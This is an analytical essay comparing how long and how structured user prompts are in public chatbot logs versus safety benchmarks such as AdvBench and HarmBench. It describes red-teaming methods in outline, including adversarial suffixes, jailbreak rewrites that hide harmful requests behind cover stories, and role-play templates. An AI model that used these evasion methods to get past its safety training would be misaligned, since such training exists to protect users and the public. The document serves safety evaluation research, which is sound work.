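# Prompt length and structure in public chat logs and in safety benchmarks

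## Which chat logs and which safety tests are being compared?

A chat log is a released collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the main public record of what people type into chatbots. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, called items, that researchers use to measure whether a model gives harmful answers. Benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench supply much of the public evidence on whether chatbots' answers are safe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) that developers cite benchmark scores in their models' system cards, auditors use them when advising on deployment, and regulators have begun to draw on them in risk assessment. The prompts in these benchmarks do not look much like the prompts in chat logs.

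A typical benchmark item has roughly the form of this request, made up for illustration:

> Write a letter that frightens someone into handing over money.

A message to a chatbot can look more like the next one, also made up:

> can you make this shorter and more polite, it has to go out tonight
>
> Dear Mr Hallam, This is my third letter about the deposit on the flat in Mill Road. When we gave back the keys on 2 June your agent walked through every room with us and signed the inventory without a single remark. Four weeks later you sent a bill for repainting the hallway, a cleaning charge and something called "administration", which together come to exactly the sum you owe us. I have photographs of every wall. I have also spoken to the couple upstairs, who tell me you did the same to the people before us. If the money is not in our account by Friday I will come to your office and you will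 regret having ignored me. Yours, D. Pryce
>
> leave the friday part in, i want him nervous

The benchmark-style request is one sentence long, and its purpose is plain. Pryce's message has an instruction, a pasted text and a closing remark, and most of it concerns an ordinary dispute over a deposit. Anything harmful is in one sentence of the letter and in the last line. A reasonable assistant might well help with the rest.

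Both messages are user prompts. A user prompt is one message from the user, without the earlier conversation, and a turn is a prompt together with the model's reply. If Pryce comes back and types "make it scarier", the model receives the letter, its own first answer and the new message together. The prefix is all of this text, up to and including the prompt that now needs an answer, so it can be very long even when that prompt is very short.

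Researchers measure length in tokens, the units of text that a model reads. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the exact count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. The mean can be misleading when lengths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the total. For example, nine prompts of 20 tokens and one of 5,000 have a median of 20 and a mean of 518, which is far from the length of any prompt in the set.

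A test set covers a class of prompts if it has enough items of that class to estimate a failure rate. Its coverage is the share of real use that falls into the classes it covers. A benchmark made up entirely of one-sentence opening requests can cover only that class. Once it has enough of these requests, adding a thousand more would make the estimated failure rate more precise without increasing coverage.

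### The four logs

WildChat is a log of conversations with two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, that the Allen Institute for AI put on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. Anyone could use them free and without an account if they allowed their conversations to be published. Users had to consent twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), and the log identifies them only by a scrambled IP address and an approximate location. The first release of about a million conversations covers April 2023 to May 2024, and collection was still going on in 2026. The Allen Institute for AI acknowledges that the hosting site mostly attracts developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations that people would avoid on a service with registration. The anonymity is partly an advantage for a comparison with safety tests,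 since it should bring in more of the requests that benchmark authors try to imitate.

A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the record to July 2025 and adds newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1. The public version needs more caution because it leaves out conversations flagged as toxic (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026), which are the ones that most resemble a safety benchmark. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that 1.54 million conversations were removed and 3.20 million remain, so the public copy is missing just under a third of the log.

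Much of what remains is repetition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* removed exact duplicates and the overlap with the first release, which left about a million English conversations. A filter on recurring seven-word sequences then cut these to about a quarter. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes more than 200,000 transcripts that probably come from one person running an automated agent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and uses only conversations from before September 2024. This repetition affects any measurement of length, because a script that sends one template 200,000 times pulls the average towards that template's length.

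Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023. The conversations came from a website that hosted their demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors could chat with two anonymous models side by side. The site served 25 models, with Vicuna as the default. It was free and required no registration, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent. The researchers report that most users were hobbyists and others in the field who wanted to test the latest systems. Someone testing a chatbot presumably has less reason to paste in a contract than someone who needs to understand one.

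Unlike the public WildChat-4.8M, this log keeps its unsafe conversations. Zheng and colleagues labelled every message with the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as violence and harassment. A flagged prompt is a user prompt that such a classifier marks as potentially harmful. About 5 per cent of the conversations contained at least one flagged message, from the user or the model. The researchers expected the true share to be higher because they found harmful messages that the classifier had missed. They also found clusters of near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in batches.

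*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had chosen to make public. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for the conversations' addresses and copied the pages with an automated browser. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, but the periods differ by product. The Grok material starts only in December 2024, and the researchers recorded no dates for Claude. ChatGPT accounts for over 70 per cent of the conversations and Claude for less than 1 per cent.

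ShareChat's users chose which conversations to share, but they were not writing for a research project, so the expectation of being read by researchers did not affect what they typed. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat, against 6.05 per cent in WildChat and 3.08 per cent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's low rate to self-selection. That may explain the difference from WildChat, but the rate in LMSYS-Chat-1M is almost as low, even though its users did not select conversations for publication.

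*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the four to a laboratory study. The researchers recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each, using one of 20 models without knowing which. Participants wrote down why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. The researchers concede that people who must explain their messages may write different ones, and that recruitment introduces a selection effect, which they consider modest. The time limit probably matters too, since it restricts how long a conversation can get, while the task gives people a reason to keep going. Paid participants doing everyday tasks also have little reason to ask for anything dangerous, so ThoughtTrace is better evidence about ordinary prompts than about flagged ones.

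The papers also count turns and tokens differently. Jin and colleagues count each message as a turn, so their turn counts have to be halved for comparison with counts of prompt-and-reply pairs. They use GPT-4o's tokenizer, whereas the LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat papers use Llama 2's, so the token counts are only roughly comparable.

None of the logs is a random sample of chatbot use, and the companies that hold most of the conversations keep them private. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat and warns that any contrast between them reflects a mix of differences in collection method, geography and model version. A pattern that appears in several of these logs deserves more trust than an average from any one of them, because the logs were collected in such different ways.

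### The two tests

AdvBench first appeared in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper on whether the safety training of chatbots holds up against deliberate attack. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes the benchmark's purpose as testing whether models meet safety requirements. AdvBench consists of harmful strings, which are texts a model should not produce, and harmful behaviours, which are instructions a model should not follow. Later papers mostly use the behaviours.

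The researchers wrote 50 behaviours for AdvBench by hand, then showed an uncensored language model five examples at a time and asked for ten more each time. Most of AdvBench is therefore a language model's imitation of a few researchers' ideas of a harmful request. This is a sensible way to get many clear-cut cases quickly, but it doesn't draw on requests people have actually sent or check the items against them.

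*Beware of Your Po!* (2025) explains that an item counts against the model if the reply makes any attempt to carry out the instruction. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same scoring rule and uses both AdvBench and HarmBench, which shows that both are still used in current research.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) created *HarmBench* to make results comparable across papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. They counted at least nine separate evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write behaviours that break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed "dual-intent" candidates, which many people would request for innocent reasons. Some HarmBench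 items include a passage of context, which makes them slightly more like Pryce's message.

A reply fails in HarmBench if the model does what the item describes or clearly tries to. Computer code that does not work still counts, because the test is meant to separate a model's willingness from its skill. A classifier, which the researchers built by further training Llama 2, reads the reply together with a description of the behaviour and returns 1 for an attempt and 0 otherwise. (For copyright items a separate program checks whether the reply reproduces the protected text.) Over N test prompts for a behaviour, the score is the average of these verdicts:

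failure rate = (1/N) × Σ c(replyᵢ, behaviour)

where c is the classifier's verdict. The HarmBench paper's own term is "attack success rate". Earlier studies had often searched replies for set phrases, and Mazeika and colleagues found that with such methods the length of the generated reply alone could change the rate by up to 30 per cent. They fixed it at 512 tokens.

The formula needs a description of the behaviour, which a real prompt does not include. Before anyone could score a reply to Pryce, somebody would have to decide whether the forbidden behaviour is editing the letter at all, keeping the threat, or making it worse. Because HarmBench filters out dual-intent requests, it avoids this difficulty but omits a kind of prompt that real users have good reason to send.

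A safety benchmark consists of a set of prompts and a scorer that judges the replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the prompts from the scorers in five other safety benchmarks, then used every scorer to judge 13 open models' replies to every prompt set. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97 per cent of the replies to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12 per cent of the same replies as unsafe. Across the study, changing the scorer affected the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call this result suggestive because they tested only 13 models. Failure rates on short and long prompts are therefore comparable only when the same scorer has judged both.

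### From test prompts to real use

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and concluded that the field's language conflates resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 one-sentence requests for threatening letters will probably refuse the next such request. But those refusals are evidence that it would notice the threat in Pryce's letter only to the extent that the letter resembles the requests it refused. The model could err by polishing the threat without comment, or by rejecting a legitimate complaint because of one angry sentence.

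Some differences in form may not matter. If models and safety filters responded to a harmful request the same way regardless of its position and the surrounding text, one-sentence items would be good stand-ins for long messages, and cheaper to use. Whether they do is an empirical question that can't be settled with a benchmark of single sentences.

One partial remedy is to weight benchmark results by how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of items that a model fails to refuse by the share of WildChat prompts in the same category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm items and 84.8 per cent of sexual ones, which sounds like a moderate difference. But self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of WildChat prompts and sexual content 5.93 per cent. The products are about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 prompts for self-harm and about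 1 in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a much lower figure for the second, which does not follow from its own inputs.)

The weighting corrects for subject matter but not for length or structure. It applies the refusal rate from a category's benchmark items to every WildChat prompt in that category, whether the prompt is a single line or the latest instalment of a long story. *Chain of Risk* (2026) instead pools WildChat prompts with HarmBench items and five other collections, after removing near-duplicates and "length outliers", and keeps AdvBench for a separate test. Zheng and colleagues also filtered by length, dropping every prompt above 1,536 characters before they sorted their log by topic. Either filter would probably remove a prompt that contains a pasted contract.

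## How long are the prompts that people send?

Most prompts are short. Half of the user prompts in ThoughtTrace, whose paid participants worked on everyday tasks, had 13 tokens or fewer, and Jin and colleagues found that prompt length stayed roughly stable as a conversation went on. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 conversations between chatbots that university teachers had configured and their intended users, mostly students. The median message was nine words long. When teachers tried out their own chatbots, the median was seven words. The ten-word request for a threatening letter in the previous section is therefore an ordinary length for a chatbot prompt.

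The averages look quite different. The next table gives the mean length of a user prompt in each log, in Llama 2 tokens, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the lengths spread around the mean. The figures for the first WildChat release come from the paper that introduced it, and the others come from Yan and colleagues.

| Log | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 69.8 | 143.5 |
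| WildChat, first release | 295.6 | 1,609 |
| WildChat, later public release | 1,993 | 8,800 |
| ShareChat, all products | 135 | 1,821 |
| ShareChat: ChatGPT | 142 | 1,192 |
| ShareChat: Perplexity | 33 | 262 |
| ShareChat: Grok | 179 | 7,000 |
| ShareChat: Gemini | 185 | 1,572 |
| ShareChat: Claude | 139 | 2,213 |

Zheng and colleagues report a mean prompt length of 69.5 tokens for their own log, so at least that figure is reliable. In every row the standard deviation is at least twice the mean, so the lengths have a heavy tail.

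Perplexity's low average fits its use as a search engine. Yan and colleagues classified 63 per cent of its prompts as requests for information, against 34 per cent for ChatGPT. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations with chatbots that can search the web. Prompts that asked for a single fact were also short, averaging 17 words against 67 for all the others.

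The ranking of the other products is less certain. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, estimates how far chance alone typically moves an average. It is about 30 tokens for Grok and 34 for Claude, so the difference between their means of 179 and 139 could easily be due to chance. A handful of messages may also account for Grok's very large standard deviation. Ten prompts of about 510,000 tokens each, among the 53,094 in the Grok material, would produce all of it and more than half of the mean.

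The mean in the overall ShareChat row, 135, matches the figures for the individual products only if each product is weighted by its number of conversations rather than its number of prompts. The standard deviation, 1,821, is too small to be consistent with those figures under either weighting. I would treat the mean as a rough guide and the standard deviation as less reliable than that.

### Three averages for one log

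Published mean prompt lengths for WildChat range from 296 to 1,993. Miroyan and colleagues report a mean of 594.9 for a random sample of 100,000 conversations from the later public release. An average for WildChat is therefore ambiguous unless the release and unit are stated.

The figures of 296 and 1,993 tokens were calculated with the same tokenizer but from different releases. The later release contains much of the first, whose prompts averaged about 296 tokens, so the prompts added since must average more than 1,993. The added conversations also come from different models. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), the description that accompanies the complete version of the later release, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 73 per cent of the release's conversations. The chatbots in the first release used neither model. Newer models accept much longer inputs, which makes them more useful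 for long documents and automated jobs.

The averages of 595 and 1,993 are for the same release but in different units. Miroyan and colleagues compare their 594.9 with an average of 57.1 words for their own log, so it is presumably also in words, while the 1,993 is in tokens. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the mean of 100,000 prompts with a standard deviation of 8,800 tokens would typically be off by only about 28 tokens.

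Measuring in words versus tokens probably explains much of the gap. English averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so 595 English words would be under 800 tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer splits many other languages into smaller pieces, and Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so a simple word counter can count a whole sentence as one word. Code causes similar problems. Even so, 3.35 tokens per word is high for a log with so much English. The gap would shrink further if one team averaged over whole conversations and the other over single messages, but some of it remains unexplained.

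### From an average to a typical prompt

Neither the first WildChat release nor LMSYS-Chat-1M comes with a published median in tokens. A rough one can be worked out by assuming that the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the lengths form the familiar bell curve. This is a common shape for quantities that cannot be negative and occasionally get very large. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, then

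median = m / √(1 + s²/m²)

σ = √ln(1 + s²/m²)

where σ is the spread of the logarithms. The share of prompts longer than some length t follows from

z = ln(t / median) / σ

share above t = 1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre.

For the first WildChat release, s/m is 1,609 / 295.6, or about 5.44. Its square is 29.6, and adding 1 gives 30.6. The square root of 30.6 is 5.53, so the median is 295.6 / 5.53, or about 53 tokens. The logarithm of 30.6 is 3.42, and the square root of that gives a σ of 1.85. A 1,000-token prompt is therefore 1.58 standard deviations above the centre, and about 5.7 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

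Under the same assumption, long prompts contain a fraction Φ(σ − z) of all prompt text. For WildChat prompts above 1,000 tokens, this is about 60 per cent.

| Log | Implied median (tokens) | Prompts above 1,000 tokens | Share of all prompt text in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 31 | 0.3% | 8% |
| WildChat, first release | 53 | 5.7% | 60% |
| WildChat, later public release | 440 | 32% | 90% |
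| ShareChat, all products | 10 | 2.2% | 60% |

If these estimates are even roughly right, a set of short test items can resemble most of the prompts in the first WildChat release but very little of their total text. Whether the share of prompts or the share of text matters more depends on whether models fail more often on long prompts than on short ones, which can't be determined from the averages.

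All the numbers in the table are estimates from a model rather than direct counts. The best check on the model comes from *PromptPrint* (2026), which studies whether people can be recognised by the way they write prompts. It took 20 WildChat prompts from each of 1,034 users and reports a mean length of 187 characters, a standard deviation of 312 and a median of 98. Applied to that mean and standard deviation, the formula gives a median of 96, 2 characters below the reported one.

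A lognormal distribution fits less well in a second check. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) finds that story requests in WildChat have a median length of 114 words, with a quarter below 53 words and a quarter above 309. A lognormal distribution with the same median and lower quartile would have an upper quartile of 245 words, so the real lengths are more skewed toward long prompts. However, the researchers had dropped all prompts under 20 words, which distorts the lower end.

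Jin and colleagues provide a looser bound. They counted all the tokens in each conversation, including replies, and found that over 90 per cent of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and nearly 60 per cent of WildChat conversations had fewer than 1,000. None of these can contain a prompt of 1,000 tokens or more, so such prompts appear in fewer than 10 per cent of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and at most a little over 40 per cent of WildChat conversations. The estimates of 0.3 and 5.7 per cent are within these limits, but so are figures several times as large.

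The lognormal model is unreliable when a few extreme messages dominate the standard deviation. For Grok, it gives a median prompt of under five tokens, which is hard to believe. The ShareChat median of 10 tokens is unreliable for the same reason, although it happens to be close to the 13 that Jin and colleagues measured. The model also can't account for the empty prompts in WildChat, whose site let users submit without typing anything, because a lognormal distribution excludes lengths of zero. The implied medians are still useful as order-of-magnitude estimates. A typical prompt in the first WildChat release or LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has tens of tokens, not hundreds.

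### Templates, heavy users and missing tails

The average prompt in WildChat's first release is more than four times as long as the average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Such differences depend a lot on how each log was collected.

Repeated templates are the most visible influence on prompt length in WildChat. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the log share its first 500 characters exactly. They found 774 templates in the later public release, which make up 39 per cent of its conversations. The ten most common account for over 15 per cent. Five hundred characters of English is about 125 tokens, so the shared opening alone is longer than the average LMSYS-Chat-1M prompt.

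The most common template, with 200,698 copies, sets out rules for an AI character in a game's group chat. Others ask for recipe ingredients in a fixed format, summaries of job advertisements or the names of financial entities in a passage. Programs sent these prompts, using a free chatbot as a component. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in bursts after September 2024, so they affect the later release but not the first.

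The exception is a template with instructions for the chatbot to act as a "prompt generator" for Midjourney, an image generator, and turn a short idea into a detailed description of a picture. The template opens 145,547 conversations, or 4.55 per cent of the later release, and these did not arrive in one of the late bursts. A person may well have typed the idea at the end, perhaps only a word or two, but the instructions above it are the same every time.

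Traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, differs in subject matter from both public logs. Requests for Midjourney prompts form a large part of WildChat but are not among the main uses of Claude.ai. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a larger share of prompts that test the limits of AI systems, including a big cluster of requests for extreme sexual or hateful content. Coding is common in all three. The comparison does not include lengths, but prompt length varies with subject. A story request in WildChat has a median of 114 words, while a request for a single fact from a search chatbot takes about 17.

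Templates probably do not explain the whole rise from 296 to 1,993 tokens. If each templated conversation contained one prompt, these prompts would make up about a quarter of the total and would have to average more than 7,000 tokens to produce the whole increase. Hicke and Tomlinson think their strict definition misses other automated use, since daily traffic stays abnormally high late in the period even after they remove the templates. A test based on the first 500 characters would miss a script that sends a different document each time with only a brief instruction before it.

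Researchers who want ordinary prompts have to limit the number of copies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests models' explanations of their own behaviour, groups WildChat prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. This rule is sensible for a varied test set, but it also changes the length distribution because it removes thousands of long templated prompts and keeps one-off questions.

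A small number of heavily used IP addresses has a similar effect. Hicke and Tomlinson set aside 3,099 scrambled addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, because they had more than 161 conversations or appeared in too many places or languages. These were 0.17 per cent of all addresses in the later release, but they accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21 per cent. People at a university or company can share an address, so addresses are a poor proxy for individuals, but any average over prompts still gives these addresses about a fifth of the weight.

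*PromptPrint* counts each user equally. Its mean prompt length is 187 characters, or roughly 47 tokens, which is less than a sixth of the average for the whole first release. Its median is about 25 tokens. Equal weighting is probably not the only reason these figures are lower. The standard deviation of 312 characters suggests that the sample contains almost no very long prompts, and only users with at least 20 prompts were included. Still, for a claim about "typical users", an average over users is a better choice than an average over messages.

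WildChat's users may be unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream chatbot. WildChat's users were closest in their mix of tasks and topics to Copilot's most active users, who write longer sentences than occasional users do. That would make WildChat's human-written prompts somewhat longer than those of the general public. The study measured the length of sentences, not whole prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

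Some published analyses exclude the long prompts that make the average so high. The topic study by Zheng and colleagues kept only prompts between 32 and 1,536 characters, or 8 to 384 tokens at four characters per token. Under the lognormal model, this filter would remove about 15 per cent of prompts for being too short and 2.5 per cent for being too long, but the long ones would contain about a quarter of all the text. The lower limit matters too, because it removes replies such as "make it scarier", which make no sense without the conversation before them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* sets a minimum of 20 words, which is reasonable for story requests but would exclude more than half of the messages in EduWild.

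### Traffic on commercial services

The public logs record conversations on websites, but much of the demand for AI models now comes through APIs, which let other programs send requests. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released records of API traffic from a company that hosts thousands of models, most of them custom models that its users had deployed. The records cover 6.12 billion requests with 35.8 trillion input tokens from April 2025 to April 2026. That is about 5,850 tokens per request, which is 84 times the average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 20 times the average in the first WildChat release, and about three times the average in the later release. Inputs range from around 100 to 100,000 tokens, and they got longer over the year while the replies got shorter.

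These ratios greatly exaggerate the difference in how much people type. An input count on such a service includes everything the model processes: the whole prefix, any tool definitions, and the system prompt (standing instructions that a chatbot's operator puts before the conversation). The public logs' averages cover only the user's own messages.

Ordinary chat can reach 5,850 tokens without a single long prompt. In ThoughtTrace the median reply was 561 tokens long. Suppose that a user sends messages of 13 tokens and gets replies of 561. When the eleventh message arrives, the model has to read 11 prompts and 10 replies:

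11 × 13 + 10 × 561 = 5,753 tokens

The user wrote 143 of them, or 2.5 per cent. Nearly all of the input in this example is the model's own earlier answers, though a real conversation would be less regular.

System prompts add to this. Liu and colleagues found that the teachers' instructions had a median length of 296 words. For the chatbots that other people went on to use, the median was 500 words, more than 50 times the length of a student's nine-word question. Most of the chatbots also had at least one reference file attached, such as a syllabus or a textbook.

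Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps, produce much longer inputs. *TraceLab* (2026) examines the requests that coding agents send. In more than 60 per cent of Claude's steps, the input already contained over 64,000 tokens before the step added anything new. Steps that began with over 256,000 tokens added a median of 762, and the median output across all of Claude's steps was 252 tokens. Many of the additions are presumably the results of the agent's own commands, and a person may have typed just one sentence at the start.

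It is not known how much of the average request on a commercial service comes from agents and how much from system prompts or old messages. Nixon and colleagues recorded the number of tokens in each request but none of the text. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable record of 1.48 billion requests to a marketplace for AI models, also without the text. The companies leave out the text to protect their customers' privacy, so outsiders cannot tell a pasted report from a page of tool definitions.

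Agents are probably not the only reason for the high average. Nixon and colleagues report that inputs to MiniMax-M2.5, which customers used heavily for coding and agents, were longer than usual. But input lengths for DeepSeek-V3.2, which was used mainly for chat and role-play on this platform, were close to the overall distribution. Role-play services often send a description of the character and the story so far with every message, which would lengthen the input even when the user writes little.

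Caching, which saves a model from processing the same opening text twice, provides another clue. Nixon and colleagues report that most requests reuse either almost none of their input or almost all of it. In the second group, the service has already processed nearly all of the input, and the new text, whether written by a person or a program, is a small addition at the end.

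## How long are safety benchmark items, and what form do they take?

A safety benchmark item usually reaches the model without any earlier conversation, so it is nearly all the model has to read. AdvBench items are very short. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes 500 harmful behaviours in AdvBench, but the file researchers now use contains 520. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) reports that these 520 requests average 16.05 Llama tokens and range from 8 to 33.

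The AdvBench paper prints 15 of the behaviours as examples. They are 8 to 19 words long, with a median of 11. Every one is a command, and nine begin with "Create", "Develop" or "Write". A typical item is a request for a tutorial on identity theft. None of the 15 includes any information about the person asking or refers to an earlier message.

HarmBench has 400 text items, plus 110 that come with an image. Of the text items, 200 are "standard" behaviours, which are self-contained requests modelled on AdvBench and a similar set. Another 100 are "copyright" behaviours, which are requests to reproduce copyrighted books or lyrics. The last 100 are "contextual" behaviours, which pair a request with a passage it refers to.

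*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the 400 items range from 6 to 39 tokens, with a mean of 17.86 and a median of 17. These figures almost certainly leave out the contextual passages, since the passage in the example that Mazeika and colleagues print would alone take more than 39 tokens. It is a profile of a fictional voter with at least twelve numbered entries, followed by a 23-word request for an email persuading her that a political party had stuffed ballot boxes.

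A researcher who loads only the requests therefore tells the model to use information about a voter without supplying that information. A response that only requests the profile would look safe, even though the model might have written the email if the prompt had included the profile.

### What the contextual items add

Mazeika and colleagues included the contextual items because many benchmark requests ask for things that are easy to find online. One of the researchers took 20 random items from each of three sets and spent ten minutes searching Google for answers. The searches succeeded for 50 per cent of the AdvBench items, 55 per cent of the MaliciousInstruct items, and none of the contextual items. A contextual item can require, for example, reading several supplied papers on how people make a drug and picking the method that would be easiest to hide at home, which a search engine cannot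 do.

Contextual items resemble Pryce's message in form but differ in where the harm lies. The voter's profile is harmless and the request is openly deceptive, whereas Pryce makes an ordinary request about a letter that contains a threat. The researchers also cut anything from the passages that could help a malicious reader, so the passages may be shorter and tamer than what a real offender would paste.

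Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher failure rates on contextual items than on standard ones across the attacks and open models they tested. This is a reason to worry about tests made up only of self-contained requests, but it does not isolate the effect of the added text, because the two groups contain different requests. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same request with and without a passage.

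The scores for contextual items are slightly less reliable too. HarmBench's classifier matched human judgements on 94.5 per cent of replies to standard items and 90.5 per cent of replies to contextual ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 89.8 and 85.5 per cent.

### Repeated requests and blunt wording

AdvBench has fewer distinct requests than items. Mazeika and colleagues merged items with the same request, partly by hand and partly with software, and counted only 58 distinct behaviours. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of items within each benchmark. Over 45 per cent of AdvBench items had at least one match at a threshold of 0.95, which they describe as near-identical, and over 11 per cent had one at 0.99.

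For comparison, they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89 per cent of AdvBench items matched another item, compared with just over 6 per cent of the mathematics problems. In HarmBench, 16 per cent of items matched another, compared with 3.5 per cent in its GSM8K sample.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because two ten-word requests that both begin with "Write a tutorial on how to" share most of their words, while mathematics problems several sentences long can vary more. But the items' short length cannot explain the count of 58 distinct behaviours.

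This repetition makes AdvBench scores less precise. If a model fails on 5 per cent of 520 independent items, the standard error of that rate is about 1 percentage point. If near-copies always get the same verdict, there are in effect only 58 independent items, and the standard error rises to about 2.9 points, more than half of the rate itself.

Golchin and Wetter also counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two benchmarks combined. Many were openly incriminating, such as "commit identity theft", "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". They argue that even a minimally skilled attacker rarely writes like this, because it makes a refusal more likely.

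That criticism is fair if a benchmark is meant to model skilled attackers. It is less convincing as a claim about chatbot users in general, because the audit did not compare the benchmarks with any chat log. Many people who type something objectionable into a chatbot are not trying to get past a safety system and have no reason to choose their words carefully.

### Other safety sets

Some safety sets have much longer items. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five recent safety sets in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. Median prompt length ranges from 55 to 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, or about 14 to 34 tokens at four characters per token. GretelAI and WildGuardMix have medians of over 700 characters, or more than 175 tokens.

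Pooled with equal weight, the five sets had a median prompt length of 157 characters and a mean of 454. Few prompts in either group are likely to be near that mean. These figures exclude prompts more than three standard deviations from the average, so the full sets contain some even longer prompts.

Bennion and colleagues' suggestion that the longer prompts test models in "nuanced real-world scenarios" is doubtful for WildGuardMix. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* describes it as derived from WildJailbreak, a set whose creators had language models rewrite direct harmful requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics each, meaning tactics for getting around a model's safety training. The 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts in that study have a median of 126 tokens and a maximum of 614. Much of the added length disguises the request, for example with a cover story, so although these prompts are longer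 than AdvBench items, they aren't necessarily more like an email or a contract that someone pasted in.

New sets with short items continue to appear. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) analyses 1,250 prompts with a median length of 21 tokens. None of the prompts exceeds 500 characters, whereas nearly 80 per cent of the models' replies do. Some of the prompts aren't requests, including one that is a statement that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument.

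The shortest items are in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a Kazakh set written to imitate the way children and teenagers talk to chatbots. Its 5,717 prompts average 42.8 characters and six words, and the longest has 103 characters. About 42 per cent contain a question mark, so the prompts sound less like orders than AdvBench items do. One prompt, about how to stop shaking before an exam, has six words in Kazakh and eight in the English translation, so the Kazakh word counts slightly understate how long the prompts would be in English.

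The researchers say that the prompts "resemble typical user queries". This is plausible for the median length, since the mostly student users in EduWild wrote a median of nine words. But the set's own lengths are not evidence for it, because the writers had instructions to keep each prompt short and limited to a single intent. The lengths also seem to vary too little, with a standard deviation of about a third of the mean, compared with at least twice the mean in every chat log.

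### Why the items are short

Benchmark authors usually start from a list of harms. Mazeika and colleagues worked from a summary of company policies, and Zaghouani and colleagues drew up subtopics within eleven categories before writing any prompts. Each entry on such a list becomes one request. The request is meant to test how a model handles that harm, so the author has little reason to add a job, a deadline or an excerpt from someone else's letter. Extra detail can also make the item harder to categorize.

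AdvBench multiplied the pattern, since a language model wrote most of its items in imitation of short examples.

Short items also suit automatic grading. In HarmBench's simplest test, the researchers use the description of a behaviour as the prompt, so the same single sentence also serves as the classifier's grading instruction. A message like Pryce's would need a separate grading instruction.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) built *HelpBench* to test advice on privacy, safety and online security. Six researchers wrote its marking schemes, one for each of the 450 questions. One expert drafted each scheme and a second checked it, often after further research. A language model then used the schemes to grade 40,500 replies. Automatic grading can therefore handle more complicated questions, but only after a lot of human work.

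Short items are also convenient for attacks that add text to them. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced AdvBench, attaches 20 adjustable tokens to each harmful request to search for strings that make a model obey it. HarmBench supports 18 attack methods, many of which rewrite the original request or place it inside a longer template. With such methods, the model reads something longer than the benchmark item. An AdvBench request with one of those strings attached has about 36 tokens on average, and one inside a role-play template may have several hundred.

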